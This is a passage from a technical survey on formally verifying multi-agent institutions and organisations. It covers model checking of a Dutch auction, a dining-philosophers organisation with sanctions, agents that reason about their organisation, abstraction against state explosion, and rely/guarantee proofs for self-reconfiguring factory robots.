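Their language for describing institutions is FIEVeL (Functions for Institutionalized Environments Verification Language). In FIEVeL, an agent can have one or more *status functions*, such as auctioneer, bidder or owner. These resemble roles, but they also include positions outside any organisation, such as being the owner of a boat. Each status function brings a set of powers and obligations. The state of the institution consists mainly of who has which status, the details attached to it (such as the current price) and the stage each obligation has reached.

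An obligation has three conditions, which determine when it starts, when the agent has fulfilled it and when the agent has violated it. The obligation is unfired until the start condition holds. It then becomes activated, and later inactive once the agent has fulfilled it, violated it or lost the status. The model checker can therefore identify which states involve a violation, whereas some other tools require the designer to mark them by hand.

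The state changes through events. Some are physical, such as a message or a tick of the clock, and others are institutional, such as a sale. A *convention* links the two by stating which message counts as which official act. The central rule of the model, slightly simplified, is:

an official act takes place ↔ its preconditions hold ∧ the agent has a status with the power to perform it ∧ the agent sends a message that counts as it

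This rule does not depend on what the agent believes or wants. The model allows every agent to send any physically possible message, or none.

### An auction that never ends

Viganò and Colombetti test the method on a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody accepts. To keep the model finite, they use four prices: too high for anyone, initial, medium and reservation, which is the lowest the auctioneer offers. A round ends when the clock ticks, and the auctioneer then has until the next tick to meet one of four obligations:

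| Bids in the round | What the auctioneer must do |
|---|---|
| Two or more | Offer the good at a higher price |
| One | Declare the good sold |
| None, price above reservation | Offer the good at a lower price |
| None, price at reservation | Withdraw the good |

They write the properties in a temporal logic with variables for agents, objects, events and norms, so the same formula serves for any number of customers. Besides A, G and F, it uses E for "on at least one possible run" and U for "until". Three of the properties concern whether the auction ends:

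1. AF (sold ∨ withdrawn)
2. AF (violation ∨ sold ∨ withdrawn)
3. E (no violation U (sold ∨ withdrawn))

The first formula requires every auction to end. It fails, as Viganò and Colombetti expected, because an auctioneer is free to ignore its obligations. The second requires every auction to end unless somebody breaks a norm. If the norms contradicted each other, every run would contain a violation, and this formula would hold whether or not auctions ended. The third formula rules out this case by requiring at least one run in which the auction ends and nobody has broken a norm. Such a run is easy to find, since a single customer can bid and the auctioneer can then declare the sale.

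The second formula was supposed to hold, but the model checker found it false. An auction can go on forever although the auctioneer meets every obligation:

1. Two customers bid at the initial price, so the auctioneer must raise it.
2. Nobody bids at the higher price, so the auctioneer must lower it again.
3. The same two customers bid at the initial price, and the auction is back at step 1.

The auctioneer does nothing wrong, and neither do the customers, who may bid whenever they have the power to. Each norm is sensible on its own, and the norms do not contradict each other. The problem is a lack of liveness, as with the two carts that pass a box back and forth all night, and a similar remedy would work. Requiring the auctioneer to draw lots after the third collision would guarantee that the auction ends.

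The earlier formal version from which Viganò and Colombetti took the rules also has the fault, which had apparently gone unnoticed there. That version assumes that auctioneers always obey their norms, but the auction can go on forever even when they do.

A separate formula tests whether agents have the powers they need, by requiring that every institutional event can happen on at least one run. If the designer forgot to give the auctioneer the power to withdraw a good, the auctioneer would still have a duty to withdraw it once the price reached the reservation price with no bids. But no message would count as a withdrawal, so even an obedient auctioneer would commit a violation. The formula would fail, revealing the missing power. The two researchers later applied the same two tests, for contradictory norms and for missing powers, to the rules of a chaired meeting.

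### How the tool works and how far it scales

A model checker cannot handle "for every agent" directly, so the tool first replaces each statement about every agent with one statement per agent, joined by "and". It then encodes everything as true-or-false variables and passes the rules to a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make a logical formula true. Each solution represents a possible step from one state of the institution to the next. The tool builds a compact model from these steps and checks the properties on it. An earlier version translated FIEVeL into the input language of SPIN, but needed too much time and memory.

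These are the figures for the Dutch auction, on a laptop with a 1.66 GHz Pentium processor and 1 GB of memory:

| Agents | Reachable states | Transitions | Time to find all steps | Time to check all properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 120 | 0.028 s | 0.005 s |
| 4 | 126 | 253 | 0.040 s | 0.011 s |
| 5 | 260 | 572 | 0.078 s | 0.028 s |
| 6 | 550 | 1,347 | 0.137 s | 0.040 s |

The times are short, but the number of states roughly doubles with each added agent. If it kept doubling, twenty agents would give about 550 × 2¹⁴ ≈ 9 million states, even with only four prices.

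A positive result also applies only to the number of agents checked. A property that holds for six agents might fail for seven, and an auction that anyone can enter has no fixed number of agents. Failures carry over to larger systems more easily. The endless auction needs only two stubborn customers, and adding a hundred others who never bid does not end it.

### Faults that any institution can have

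Some of these properties make sense for every institution, whatever its purpose. Viganò collects several in *A Metamodel for Verifying Institutions*:

- Every institutional event can happen.
- Every convention can take effect, so that the message and the official act it counts as occur together.
- Every norm can become active, and an agent can then either fulfil or violate it.
- Every active obligation ends at some point.
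- No agent can cancel its own obligation.

An institution that fails one of these tests may still work, but its designer has probably made a mistake. Viganò applied the tests to rules for buying and selling that Cliffe, De Vos and Padget had published. Under these rules, ownership passes to the customer once the merchant has sent the goods and the customer has paid, in either order. The model checker built the model and tested all the properties in 0.25 seconds, and found two violations.

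One problem is that only the owner has the power to transfer ownership. If the goods arrive before the customer pays, the payment is supposed to count as the transfer, but the merchant still owns the goods at that point. The customer's payment cannot count as the merchant's act, so ownership does not transfer even though both sides have done what they should. Viganò fixes this by treating the transfer as an event that follows from the payment, without anyone needing the power to bring it about.

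The other fault is that a customer's request obliges the merchant to send the goods, but the merchant can cancel this obligation by refusing, so it hardly binds the merchant. Viganò suggests that a request should only oblige the merchant to answer, and that agreeing should create the duty to deliver. The supplier specified in RNS had the opposite problem, because a request for up to 100 units bound it whether it agreed or not. Under Viganò's rule, the supplier would have to answer every order but could refuse any of them without penalty.

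### What rules cannot make an agent do

All these results treat the agents as black boxes, so they hold both for a buyer's agent with ten lines of code and for one built on a large language model. Researchers have recently revived electronic institutions for agents of the latter kind. A firm can also replace its agent without the operator having to repeat the check. The drawback is that the verifier cannot use any knowledge of what agents will choose to do.

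Viganò and Colombetti, in *Model Checking Norms and Sanctions in Institutions*, show where this limit lies. In their example, members of a group can ask the holder of a resource to hand it over. Once the holder has accepted the request, it has the power to give the resource away. They check two properties:

- AG (the holder accepts a request → AF the requester becomes the new holder)
- AG (the holder accepts a request → AF the holder gives the resource away)

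The two look almost the same, but they respond differently to changes in the rules:

| Rules | Requester becomes the holder | Holder gives the resource away |
|---|---|---|
| The holder has the power to give | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The holder also has an obligation to give by a deadline | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| If the holder misses the deadline, the institution reassigns the resource | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

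A power makes an act possible, and an obligation makes its omission a violation, but neither makes the agent act. The last rule guarantees the outcome without relying on the agent to act. Viganò and Colombetti consider the remaining property impossible to satisfy because it would require forcing an autonomous agent to act. The only way around this is to change what counts as acting. An institution could decide that accepting a request counts as giving the resource, or that failing to answer a question counts as answering "no". That may conflict with the human rules the institution is supposed to reflect.

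The guarantee also covers only the institution's official records. If the resource is the right to use a database, changing the records may be enough. If it is a box in a warehouse, the institution can reassign the job of moving it to another cart as soon as the deadline passes, but the box stays where the first cart left it.

For the remaining cases, the same paper offers conditional guarantees by defining versions of the temporal operators that cover only runs in which certain agents keep certain norms. A designer can then check whether accepted requests always lead to a transfer if holders obey their norms, with no assumption about anyone else. This shows the system's operator whose obedience the service depends on, though it doesn't make holders obey. The operator can inspect those agents if they are all staff, but needs a fallback such as the automatic reassignment if some are strangers.

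### Choice within a protocol

OMNI's designers complained that ISLANDER's protocols are too rigid to leave agents any choices of their own. The complaint is fair with regard to the form of the conversation, because under AMELI an agent cannot skip a step, answer out of turn or send a message that the protocol's designer did not provide.

A protocol determines which messages are valid at each point, but each agent chooses which of them to send and when. ISLANDER specifies the society and leaves the agents' internal design to their owners. Its performative structures also include points where agents choose which scene to enter next, and an agent can take part in several scenes at once. Agents can keep considerable freedom even under very strict rules, as in the Dutch auction. The only thing a customer can do is accept the current price. Deciding when to accept is still a strategic problem,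 because waiting makes the fish cheaper but risks losing it to somebody else. Each firm can solve that problem however it likes and keep its method secret.

This reply works well for auctions, where most of the value lies in the participants' private judgement and nobody wants bidders to improvise with the procedure. It also means the operator must accept whatever strategies the agents choose. This freedom makes the endless auction possible, which happens when two customers keep bidding at one price and refuse the next one up.

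The reply is weaker where agents must handle surprises, because strict scenes allow only the moves that somebody thought of in advance. A cart that finds a fallen shelf blocking the aisle may know exactly what the other nine should do, but if no scene includes a message about obstacles, its governor will discard the warning. A designer can relax the protocol and rely on sanctions instead, but then has to consider how agents will respond to them.

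## Checking rules and agents together

An agent's response to a sanction depends on how it makes decisions, so a verifier cannot predict it from the rules alone. In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer model an organisation's norms and sanctions together with the programs of the agents that act in it. The designer of an open system does not know which agents will join, but can write sample agents and check whether the norms affect them as intended. If a sample agent provably reaches its goal without breaking a norm, the designer can publish it as a guide for outside developers.

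### Philosophers who may break the protocol

The test case is a version of the dining philosophers, a standard problem about sharing resources. Five agents sit at a round table with five chopsticks, one between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs the sticks on both its left and its right to eat. If every agent picks up its left stick and waits for the right one, they all wait forever, which is a deadlock.

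One known solution is a protocol in which odd-numbered agents pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. Agents 2 and 3, for example, both reach first for the stick between them. Whichever one doesn't get it has to wait empty-handed, which leaves its other stick free for another agent.

Dennis and colleagues enforce this protocol rather than regiment it, to preserve the agents' autonomy. Under regimentation, the organisation would ignore any attempt to pick up the wrong stick first. Under enforcement, an agent may start with either stick, but it loses its food if it starts with the wrong one. An agent that has no food and has put both sticks down gets a new portion as a reward.

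### How ORWELL turns an action into a sanction

The organisation is a program in ORWELL, a language for writing organisations separately from their agents. An ORWELL program has four parts:

- *Brute facts* describe the situation, such as which sticks are on the table and which agents have food.
- *Effect rules* determine how an action changes the brute facts, and under what conditions.
- *Counts-as rules* derive institutional facts, such as a violation, from the brute facts.
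- *Sanction rules* change the brute facts in response to institutional facts, for example by removing an agent's food.

Agent 1 has stick 1 on its right and stick 2 on its left. These are the rules that matter if it reaches for the left stick first, in slightly simplified notation:

- Effect: `{down(2)} pick up left {not down(2), hold(1,left), return(up)}`
- Counts-as: `{hold(1,left), not hold(1,right), food(1)} => {violation(1)}`
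- Sanction: `{violation(1)} => {not food(1), punished(1)}`

The organisation handles the action in a fixed cycle:

1. It takes agent 1's action from the queue.
2. It applies the effect rule. Stick 2 is on the table, so agent 1 now holds it.
3. It applies the counts-as rules until no more of them apply, since one institutional fact can trigger another. Agent 1 has food and holds only its left stick, which counts as a violation.
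4. It applies the sanction rules, so agent 1 loses its food and the organisation records the punishment.
5. It returns the result "up" to agent 1.

The result refers only to the stick. Agent 1 finds out about the food later, when it tries to eat and gets the answer "no".

The organisation processes one action at a time, so two agents can never grab the same stick at once. A reviewer objected that this is unrealistic for a system with thousands of agents. Dennis and colleagues reply that a large system would divide its functions among several such components running in parallel, but they leave open how to combine them.

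### How AJPF explores the runs

The model checker is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a program model checker that extends Java PathFinder, a tool for Java programs, to agents that act on beliefs, goals and intentions. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes it in full.

Several agent languages have interpreters that use a common Java toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, so agents written in different languages can run in the same system. An ORWELL organisation fits into this toolkit quite easily because its facts resemble an agent's beliefs and its rules resemble an agent's plans.

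AJPF explores the runs as follows:

1. It executes the system on a special virtual machine. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, such as agent 1 or agent 2 acting, it saves the state and follows one option.
2. It translates the negation of the property into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs, and advances this automaton along with the program. If the automaton accepts a run, that run violates the property.
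3. When it reaches the end of a run or a state it has met before, it returns to the latest choice with an untried option.
4. It reports "false" as soon as it finds a violating run, and "true" once no untried options remain.

To keep the number of states down, AJPF treats many stretches of Java code as single steps and can ignore details such as counters when it compares states. It also usually tests the property only after a complete reasoning cycle, which for the organisation means all five steps above.

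Properties can refer to what an agent believes, wants or intends, as well as what it does. A designer can therefore check why an agent acted, which they cannot learn from the message protocols of an electronic institution. Saying that the organisation "believes" a fact means only that the fact is in its records.

### Three systems and three properties

"For time reasons", Dennis and colleagues reduced the table from five agents to three. They combined the organisation with three different groups of agents:

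- In System A, all the agents obey the protocol. Agents 1 and 3 start with the right stick, and agent 2 with the left.
- In System B, the agents are identical and all start with the right stick, so agent 2 breaks the protocol.
- In System C, the agents act almost at random. Each can take up to five actions in a run, and may put a stick down before it has eaten.

The agents in Systems A and B are programs in the agent language GOAL, and AJPF can access their beliefs and goals. Each of these agents has the goal of having eaten and keeps its sticks until it has eaten. The agents in System C are black boxes.

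The three properties are:

1. Whenever all agents hold their right stick, or all hold their left, at least one of them believes that it has eaten. That agent will soon put its stick down, so there is no deadlock.
2. An agent that has been punished never has food again.
3. After an agent breaks the protocol, it either stays without food forever or receives a reward at some point.

These are all nine results:

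| | System A (obedient) | System B (identical) | System C (almost random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | True: 8,214 states, 40 min | False: 432 states, 2 min | False: 46 states, 16 s |
| Property 2 | True: 8,214 states, 40 min | True: 5,622 states, 30 min | False: 57 states, 11 s |
| Property 3 | True: 9,878 states, 1 h 7 min | True: 10,352 states, 1 h 2 min | True: 256,049 states, 15 h |

The false results came quickly because AJPF could stop at the first violating run. Checking Property 3 required about 26 times as many states in System C as in System A and took about 13 times as long. The first attempt timed out, and AJPF finished the check only after technical improvements.

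The random agents are harder to check, even though they have almost no internal state, because they keep trying impossible actions, such as picking up a stick that somebody else holds. This leads to many situations that sensible agents never reach. Dennis and colleagues conclude that an organisation is probably much easier to verify with known agents than with entirely random ones.

### Why Systems B and C fail

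The paper does not show the violating runs, but they are easy to reconstruct from the rules. In System B, each agent picks up its right stick and waits for its left. The organisation detects that agent 2 has broken the protocol and takes its food as a sanction, but agent 2 keeps the stick, so the deadlock remains. Property 1 fails in System C for a similar reason, because three random agents can easily pick up the same three sticks before any of them has eaten.

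Property 2 fails in System C because of the reward. A random agent starts with the wrong stick, loses its food as punishment and puts the stick down again. It now has no food and no sticks, which counts as good behaviour, so the organisation gives it a new portion of food. In System A, no agent is ever punished.

Property 2 holds in System B for a reason that should worry the designer. Agent 2 always starts with its right stick, so it loses its food at once and can never eat. It waits to eat before putting a stick down, so it never puts one down and never earns a new portion. If it also gets its left stick, it keeps both forever. With three agents at the table, each of its neighbours needs one of those sticks, so neither can eat after that.

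One disobedient agent can therefore bring the table to a standstill, and the sanction meant to keep the table moving contributes to this. System B still passed the tests for Properties 2 and 3 because none of the three properties requires that every agent eventually eats. Adding that requirement would reveal the problem immediately. One possible repair is a sanction that also returns the stick to the table, though agent 2 would then have to learn that it no longer holds the stick.

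The rules together guarantee Property 3 in all three systems. A violation removes the agent's food in the same cycle. Only one rule gives food back, and it also records a reward. So the agent either stays without food or receives a reward, whatever it does and however many others are at the table. This argument takes a few lines, while AJPF needed 15 hours for three agents.

The search still has an advantage because it examines the running code, including any mistakes in it. Dennis and colleagues had to rework ORWELL's definition to fit the toolkit and did not verify that their version behaves exactly like the original, so their results apply to the prototype.

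### A fault that only obedient agents reveal

The experiment also exposed a mistake in the organisation. In an early version, an agent that tried to pick up a stick held by another agent received no result at all. Suppose agent 3 holds the stick between itself and agent 1. This is what could happen next:

1. Agent 1 follows the protocol and tries to pick up that stick, which is on its right.
2. The attempt fails, but the organisation returns nothing.
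3. Agent 1's program has an empty place where the result should be, and in some runs it goes on as if it held the stick.
4. Agent 1 picks up its left stick, as the protocol requires once it has the right one.
5. The organisation finds that agent 1 holds only its left stick and takes away its food.

Agent 1 tried to obey but was punished because the organisation had not given it the information it needed. Dennis and colleagues fixed the fault by having a failed attempt return "down".

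Random agents would probably not have revealed this fault. The property that exposed it fails for agents in general, so a "false" for System C indicated a problem only because the agents were written to follow the protocol. A designer who checks only the rules, or only arbitrary agents, can easily miss a norm that is clear and consistent but that a willing agent lacks the information to follow.

### Agents that reason about their organisation

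The GOAL agents follow the protocol because a programmer wrote it into their plans. They have no description of the organisation and could not adapt if its rules changed. AORTA, a component that a programmer can add to an agent, gives the agent such a description and a way to reason about it. In *Model Checking AORTA*, Jensen (2015) extended AJPF to check agents equipped with AORTA.

An AORTA agent stores the organisation's roles, objectives and obligations alongside its own beliefs and goals. Before each round of its ordinary reasoning, it goes through three phases:

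1. *Obligation check.* The agent determines which obligations have become active, which it has fulfilled and which it has violated. If Bob has the role of borrower and takes out a book, for example, a duty to return it by a deadline becomes active.
2. *Option generation.* The agent lists what it could do in the organisation, such as take on or give up a role, work on an objective, delegate one, or pass on information that others need.
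3. *Action execution.* The agent applies rules of the form "option : context → action" and acts on at most one option.

The agent's programmer writes the rules for the last phase, so an agent may know its obligations and still decide not to act on them. Jensen also adds two operators to AJPF's property language. One tests whether something is in an agent's picture of the organisation, and the other tests whether the agent currently has a given option.

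In the test system, Alice and Bob write a scientific paper. Alice takes the role of editor and is responsible for the title, abstract, section titles and conclusion. Bob takes the role of writer and is responsible for the sections and references. He cannot start until Alice has finished the first draft, and she cannot complete the paper without his sections. The whole system has 251 states. These are six of the twelve properties that Jensen checked:

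| Property | Result | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice eventually becomes editor | True | 6 | 14 s |
| Alice eventually becomes a writer | False | 11 | 40 s |
| Alice eventually knows that Bob is a writer | True | 21 | 1 min 38 s |
| Alice eventually informs Bob that the first draft is finished | True | 251 | 8 min 51 s |
| Every obligation is eventually fulfilled | True | 251 | 10 min 33 s |
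| Alice eventually believes that the paper is finished | True | 167 | 8 min 34 s |

These experiments go beyond the dining philosophers example by testing mostly liveness properties and by covering what each agent knows about the organisation. The last property comes close to operability, since it concerns whether the group gets its job done. In the warehouse, a similar test could check that every carrier eventually knows which agent is the marshal. The test would fail if the post were vacant, so the designer would discover the problem before any carts stopped at the aisles.

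The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, though. Alice and Bob take every role they can and commit to every obligation, and their work cannot fail, because an agent "writes the abstract" by adding the belief that the abstract exists. The experiment therefore tests whether two willing agents can coordinate. It includes no agent that refuses, makes mistakes or misses a deadline.

AORTA also has no central record like ORWELL's. Each agent has its own beliefs about the organisation, and the properties concern these beliefs. If Alice wrongly believed that the paper was finished, the last property would still hold. Jensen mentions another limit, which is that AJPF treats each AORTA cycle as one indivisible step, so a designer cannot check anything that happens within it.

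### Where the time goes

AJPF took around ten minutes for Alice and Bob's 251 states, which is very slow for a model checker. Jensen also generated all the states first and then checked the properties on the finished graph. Checking a single property then took from under 10 milliseconds to about 3 seconds, and checking a combination of most of them took 16 seconds. Nearly all the time had gone into running the agents' programs.

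Dennis, Fisher and colleagues found the same weakness when they repeated an older test, in which two robots find and burn rubbish on a five-by-five grid. Spin, the model checker that Huget and colleagues used for electronic institutions, had verified one property in 65 seconds, using 333,413 states. AJPF took 9 hours, although it needed only 23,655 states. AJPF is slow because each step between states runs a lot of Java code, which the special virtual machine executes slowly.

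One remedy is to separate generating the model from checking it. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster use AJPF to generate the model, then pass it to Spin or to PRISM, which can also calculate probabilities. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) bypass AJPF by translating agents written in vGOAL, an extension of GOAL, into input for two fast model checkers. They tested the method on a logistics system with three real robots.

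When a tool checks a translated model, the translation can introduce errors. Yang and Holvoet deal with this by proving that their models are equivalent to the vGOAL specifications. AJPF avoids the problem by checking the code that the agent will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends AJPF for that reason, and adds that the check does not slow the agent down because it takes place before operation. The developers also maintain AJPF, and have released a new version of the software package that contains it, *The MCAPL Framework* (2024).

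### State explosion and abstraction

A faster tool only postpones the larger problem of state explosion. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues tested auction and task-sharing systems with up to about six agents, and the number of states grew exponentially with each agent they added.

*Abstraction* reduces the number of states by leaving out details that should not affect the property. Contet and colleagues proposed in 2008 to abstract over what the holder of a role can do. For the dining agents, a verifier could replace each obedient agent's program with a list of six stages:

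1. hungry, with no stick
2. hungry, with one stick
3. hungry, with both sticks
4. fed, with both sticks
5. fed, with one stick
6. fed, with no stick

These stages and the order in which each agent takes its sticks determine which sticks are on the table. Three agents have at most 6³ = 216 combinations of stages, compared with the 8,214 states that AJPF explored for System A. The result would also apply to any other agent that keeps to the same stages, so an operator could replace one agent without checking the whole table again.

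The verifier still has to show that each program keeps to these stages, but this is a much smaller task because it involves one agent at a time. If the program is secret, a governor like those in AMELI could block any action outside the list, but the organisation would then be regimenting the protocol after all.

The stages also have to be specific enough. In System C, the description allows a role-holder to do almost anything, which makes the search larger and causes Property 1 to fail. A description that assumes too much about the agents can instead hide violations. The six stages assume that an agent stays where it is when it fails to pick up a stick. The early GOAL agents did not do this because of the missing result, so the abstract model would have shown no violation even though the real agents broke the protocol.

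A safer method is to build the abstract model automatically from the detailed one. Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, present a tool that removes variables from the descriptions of the individual agents, without ever generating the states of the whole system. Where an action depends on a removed variable, the abstract model allows for every value that the variable might have had. It therefore contains all the behaviour of the detailed model, and possibly some extra behaviour:

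- If a property holds on every run of the abstract model, it holds on every run of the detailed one.
- If it fails in the abstract model, the violating run may be one that the detailed model does not have, and the verifier has to look more closely.

Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the method to systems with clocks and test it on a simplified model of Estonian elections. A coercer threatens to punish voters who take part, and the property is that a voter can escape punishment only by abstaining. These are the numbers of states with one candidate, when voters cannot change their vote:

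| Voters | Detailed model | Strongest abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 39 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 470 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 13 million | 58,000 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 620,000 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 6.3 million |
| 7 | Out of memory | 64 million |

For four voters, the abstraction reduced memory use from 1,182 to 15 megabytes and the time from 59 seconds to less than one. But the number of states still grows exponentially. Each additional voter multiplies it by about 50 in the detailed model and by 10 to 12 in the abstract one. At that rate, ten voters would need about 64 billion states. Abstraction allowed the model to include three more voters, which is useful for checking a small team of robots but makes little difference for a national election.

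The benefit also depends on which variables the verifier removes. The strongest abstraction keeps the details of one voter's choice and punishment but drops them for everyone else. Removing only the vote count and the turnout brought no benefit. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to choose the variables automatically and recommend asking an expert on the system.

Checks of newer systems are no larger. *UFO3* (2025) describes an orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to devices, and reports checking it for safety and deadlock with three tasks and three devices. The model had 7,168 distinct states, and the paper warns that this number grows quickly in larger cases. A guarantee for any number of agents requires a general proof, like the short argument for Property 3.

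## Robots that reassign their own tools

A verifier can cover any number of agents by examining each one separately and combining the results. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to systems that reorganise themselves while they run. In its *Restore Invariant Approach*, the designer specifies a condition that every working arrangement of the system must meet. When a failure breaks the condition, the system must find a new arrangement that restores it, but can choose which one.

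Their main example is a factory cell with three robots and two carts that carry workpieces between them. The robots make a hole in each workpiece, put a screw in the hole and then tighten the screw. Every robot has a tool for each task, but changing tools takes time, so each robot normally keeps to one task. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Systems with Self-x Properties* (Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif, 2006) describes an earlier version of the cell.

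If the drilling robot's drill breaks, the cell can't process new workpieces because no other robot is set up to drill. In an example from Güdemann and colleagues, the drilling robot swaps tasks with the one that tightens screws, while the middle robot goes on inserting them. The carts also need new routes, and workpieces have to enter the cell from the other side to reach the three tools in the right order.

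This is a controlled change, with only its moment and outcome left open.

### The corridor of correct behaviour

Nafz and colleagues divide the system's states into functional states, in which it can do its job, and reconfiguration states, in which it can't until it changes its configuration. The functional states form the *corridor of correct behaviour*. A broken tool, a departing robot or a new type of order can push the system out of the corridor, and the system then tries to return.

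The designer describes the corridor with a formula, the *invariant*, because listing all its states would take too long. Leaving out the carts' routes, the cell's invariant has two conditions:

- Coverage: ∀ workpiece w in the cell, ∀ tool t in task(w), ∃ robot r: assigned(r) = t
- Availability: ∀ robot r: assigned(r) ∈ available(r)

The invariant is true when every tool that the workpieces in the cell require is assigned to some robot, and every robot's assigned tool is one that it has in working order. Despite its name, the invariant can become false, and the system's goal is to keep it true.

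The formula refers only to the current state, so a program can evaluate it at any moment. If the corridor depended on a statement such as "every workpiece will eventually get its screw", the program would have to predict the future to check whether the system was still inside it.

Three robots with three possible tools each have 3³ = 27 possible assignments. Only six of these use all three tools. If nothing but drills can break, the number of valid assignments falls like this:

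| Robots with a working drill | Valid assignments |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 |

Each failure reduces the system's redundancy, and the remaining tools must also be on the right robots. Suppose two robots can only tighten screws and the third still has all its tools. Every kind of tool then works somewhere in the cell, but no assignment is valid because the third robot would have to both drill and insert. Güdemann and colleagues mention that one robot could take on several tasks, though production would be much slower. The 2013 invariant excludes this option because it requires each robot to have exactly one assigned tool.

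The invariant describes good configurations, but Nafz and colleagues want to guarantee *correct processing* of the workpieces. This means that the steps completed on a workpiece always form the beginning of its task list, and that a workpiece leaves the cell only after going through the whole list.

### Stopping before the change

A separate layer of software, the *observer/controller*, manages the reorganisation. It stays passive while the invariant holds, apart from monitoring it. When a tool breaks, the following happens:

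1. The observer detects that the invariant no longer holds and notifies the controller.
2. The controller sets a flag on the robots, which tells them to enter a *quiescent state*. In this state, an agent is passive and does nothing that could disturb the change.
3. An algorithm calculates a new assignment.
4. A checking program either passes the assignment on or blocks it.
5. The controller gives the robots their new tools and clears the flag, and they resume work.

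In the cell, a quiescent robot stops completely and applies no tool. Otherwise it could start on a workpiece with its old tool while the carts are already following their new routes. In many systems, only the part affected by the failure has to stop, though that part can be hard to identify.

A second flag signals to a robot that a reorganisation has taken place. The robots run at their own speeds, so a reorganisation can begin and end between two steps of a slow robot. Without the second flag, that robot might not detect that its assignment had changed.

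The observer/controller can be a single program or a set of programs spread across the robots. Nafz and colleagues built both versions for the cell. The central version passes the problem to a constraint solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy a set of conditions. In the distributed version, robots form a coalition, which should be the smallest group that can repair the cell. *Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) explains that a coalition can reorganise itself while the other agents continue working. It also notes that a central controller is a bottleneck, and that if it fails, the whole system loses its means of repair.

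### What each component relies on and guarantees

The proof uses *rely/guarantee reasoning*, a technique from the early 1980s for programs that run in parallel. Each component has a *guarantee*, which limits what it may do in any step, and a *rely*, which states what it assumes about everything around it. These are the main ones in the cell:

| Component | Guarantee | Rely |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | It never changes its own assigned tool, never violates correct processing, and remains stopped until the controller releases it. | Its assigned tool changes only during a reorganisation, and nobody else changes its internal data. |
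| Observer/controller | It releases a robot only if the invariant holds, and changes assigned tools only during a reorganisation. | Robots do not release themselves. |

No component relies on the tools working. The environment may change a robot's list of available tools at any time, so the proof allows for any breakage or repair.

The robots rely on the controller and the controller relies on the robots, which could make the reasoning circular. *A Formal Framework for Compositional Verification of Organic Computing Systems* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by ordering the guarantees in time. If a component's rely has held up to step i, its guarantee must hold up to step i + 1. No component can then be the first to violate its guarantee, because it would have to do so while all the others' guarantees still held.

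A *compositionality theorem* specifies what the verifier has to prove before the separate guarantees add up to one for the whole system. The 2013 version has six obligations:

1. *Each component keeps its guarantee as long as its rely holds.* For a robot, the verifier has to prove this about the robot's program.
2. *No component's guarantee allows it to violate the system's guarantee or another component's rely.* Robots rely on their tools staying the same during production, for example, so the controller's guarantee must rule out such changes.
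3. *A component that changes nothing keeps its guarantee.* A robot may wait while others work.
4. *Several acceptable changes in a row amount to an acceptable change.* Other components may take many steps between two steps of one robot, and the robot's rely has to survive them all.
5. *Whatever the outside world is allowed to do is compatible with every component's rely.* A robot therefore cannot rely on its drill never breaking.
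6. *At least one permitted starting state exists.* Without one, obligation 1 would be true only because no run could ever begin.

Only obligation 1 involves the programs. The other five concern a starting state, a single step or two steps in a row, so they can be proved in ordinary logic without reasoning about long runs. The group proved the theorem with KIV, an interactive theorem prover, and can apply it directly in computer-checked proofs about particular systems.

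### One proof for any number of robots

For any one robot, everything that happens between two of its steps is a single change in its environment. That change can come from one other robot or two hundred, because obligation 4 ensures that a series of acceptable steps counts as one acceptable step. The proof about a robot therefore doesn't depend on how many others there are. If all the robots run the same program, the verifier proves obligation 1 once, and the theorem extends the result to any finite number of them.

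According to Nafz and colleagues, the result also holds when robots fail completely, leave or join while the system is running. Intuitively, an absent robot is like one that does nothing, which obligation 3 allows. A new robot satisfies the same guarantee as the others, and the others already tolerate any behaviour that this guarantee permits.

The method avoids state explosion because the verifier never lists the combined states of all the robots. Güdemann and colleagues had model-checked the earlier version of the cell, and their result covered exactly three robots.

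The verifier still needs a separate proof for each type of agent. If the ten warehouse carts came from four manufacturers, the verifier would need four proofs, one for each manufacturer's program. A manufacturer could write its own proof and keep the program secret, since the rely and the guarantee describe only external behaviour, but the operator would then have to trust that proof. Electronic institutions can admit a buyer's agent without knowing anything about its program, whereas this method does not cover a robot that ignores the signal to stop.

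Individual robots have very little autonomy in this design. They cannot refuse an assignment or choose a tool for themselves. The observer/controller may choose any assignment that satisfies the invariant. In the distributed version, the coalition of robots makes this choice.

### Checking the answer instead of the algorithm

The proof about the robots depends on the controller releasing them only if the invariant holds. Verifying the algorithm that calculates the assignments would be the most direct way to show this, but it is often impractical. In *Ensuring Correct Self-Reconfiguration in Safety-Critical Applications by Verified Result Checking*, Fischer, Nafz and colleagues (2011) used two such algorithms: an off-the-shelf constraint solver with about 40,000 lines of code, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions and can return an invalid one.

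Their alternative is *verified result checking*. A small program, the *result checker*, tests each result of the unverified algorithm before the controller applies it. The verifier proves only that the result checker is correct. No invalid assignment reaches the robots, even when the algorithm is wrong, and the designer can replace the algorithm while the system runs without a new proof.

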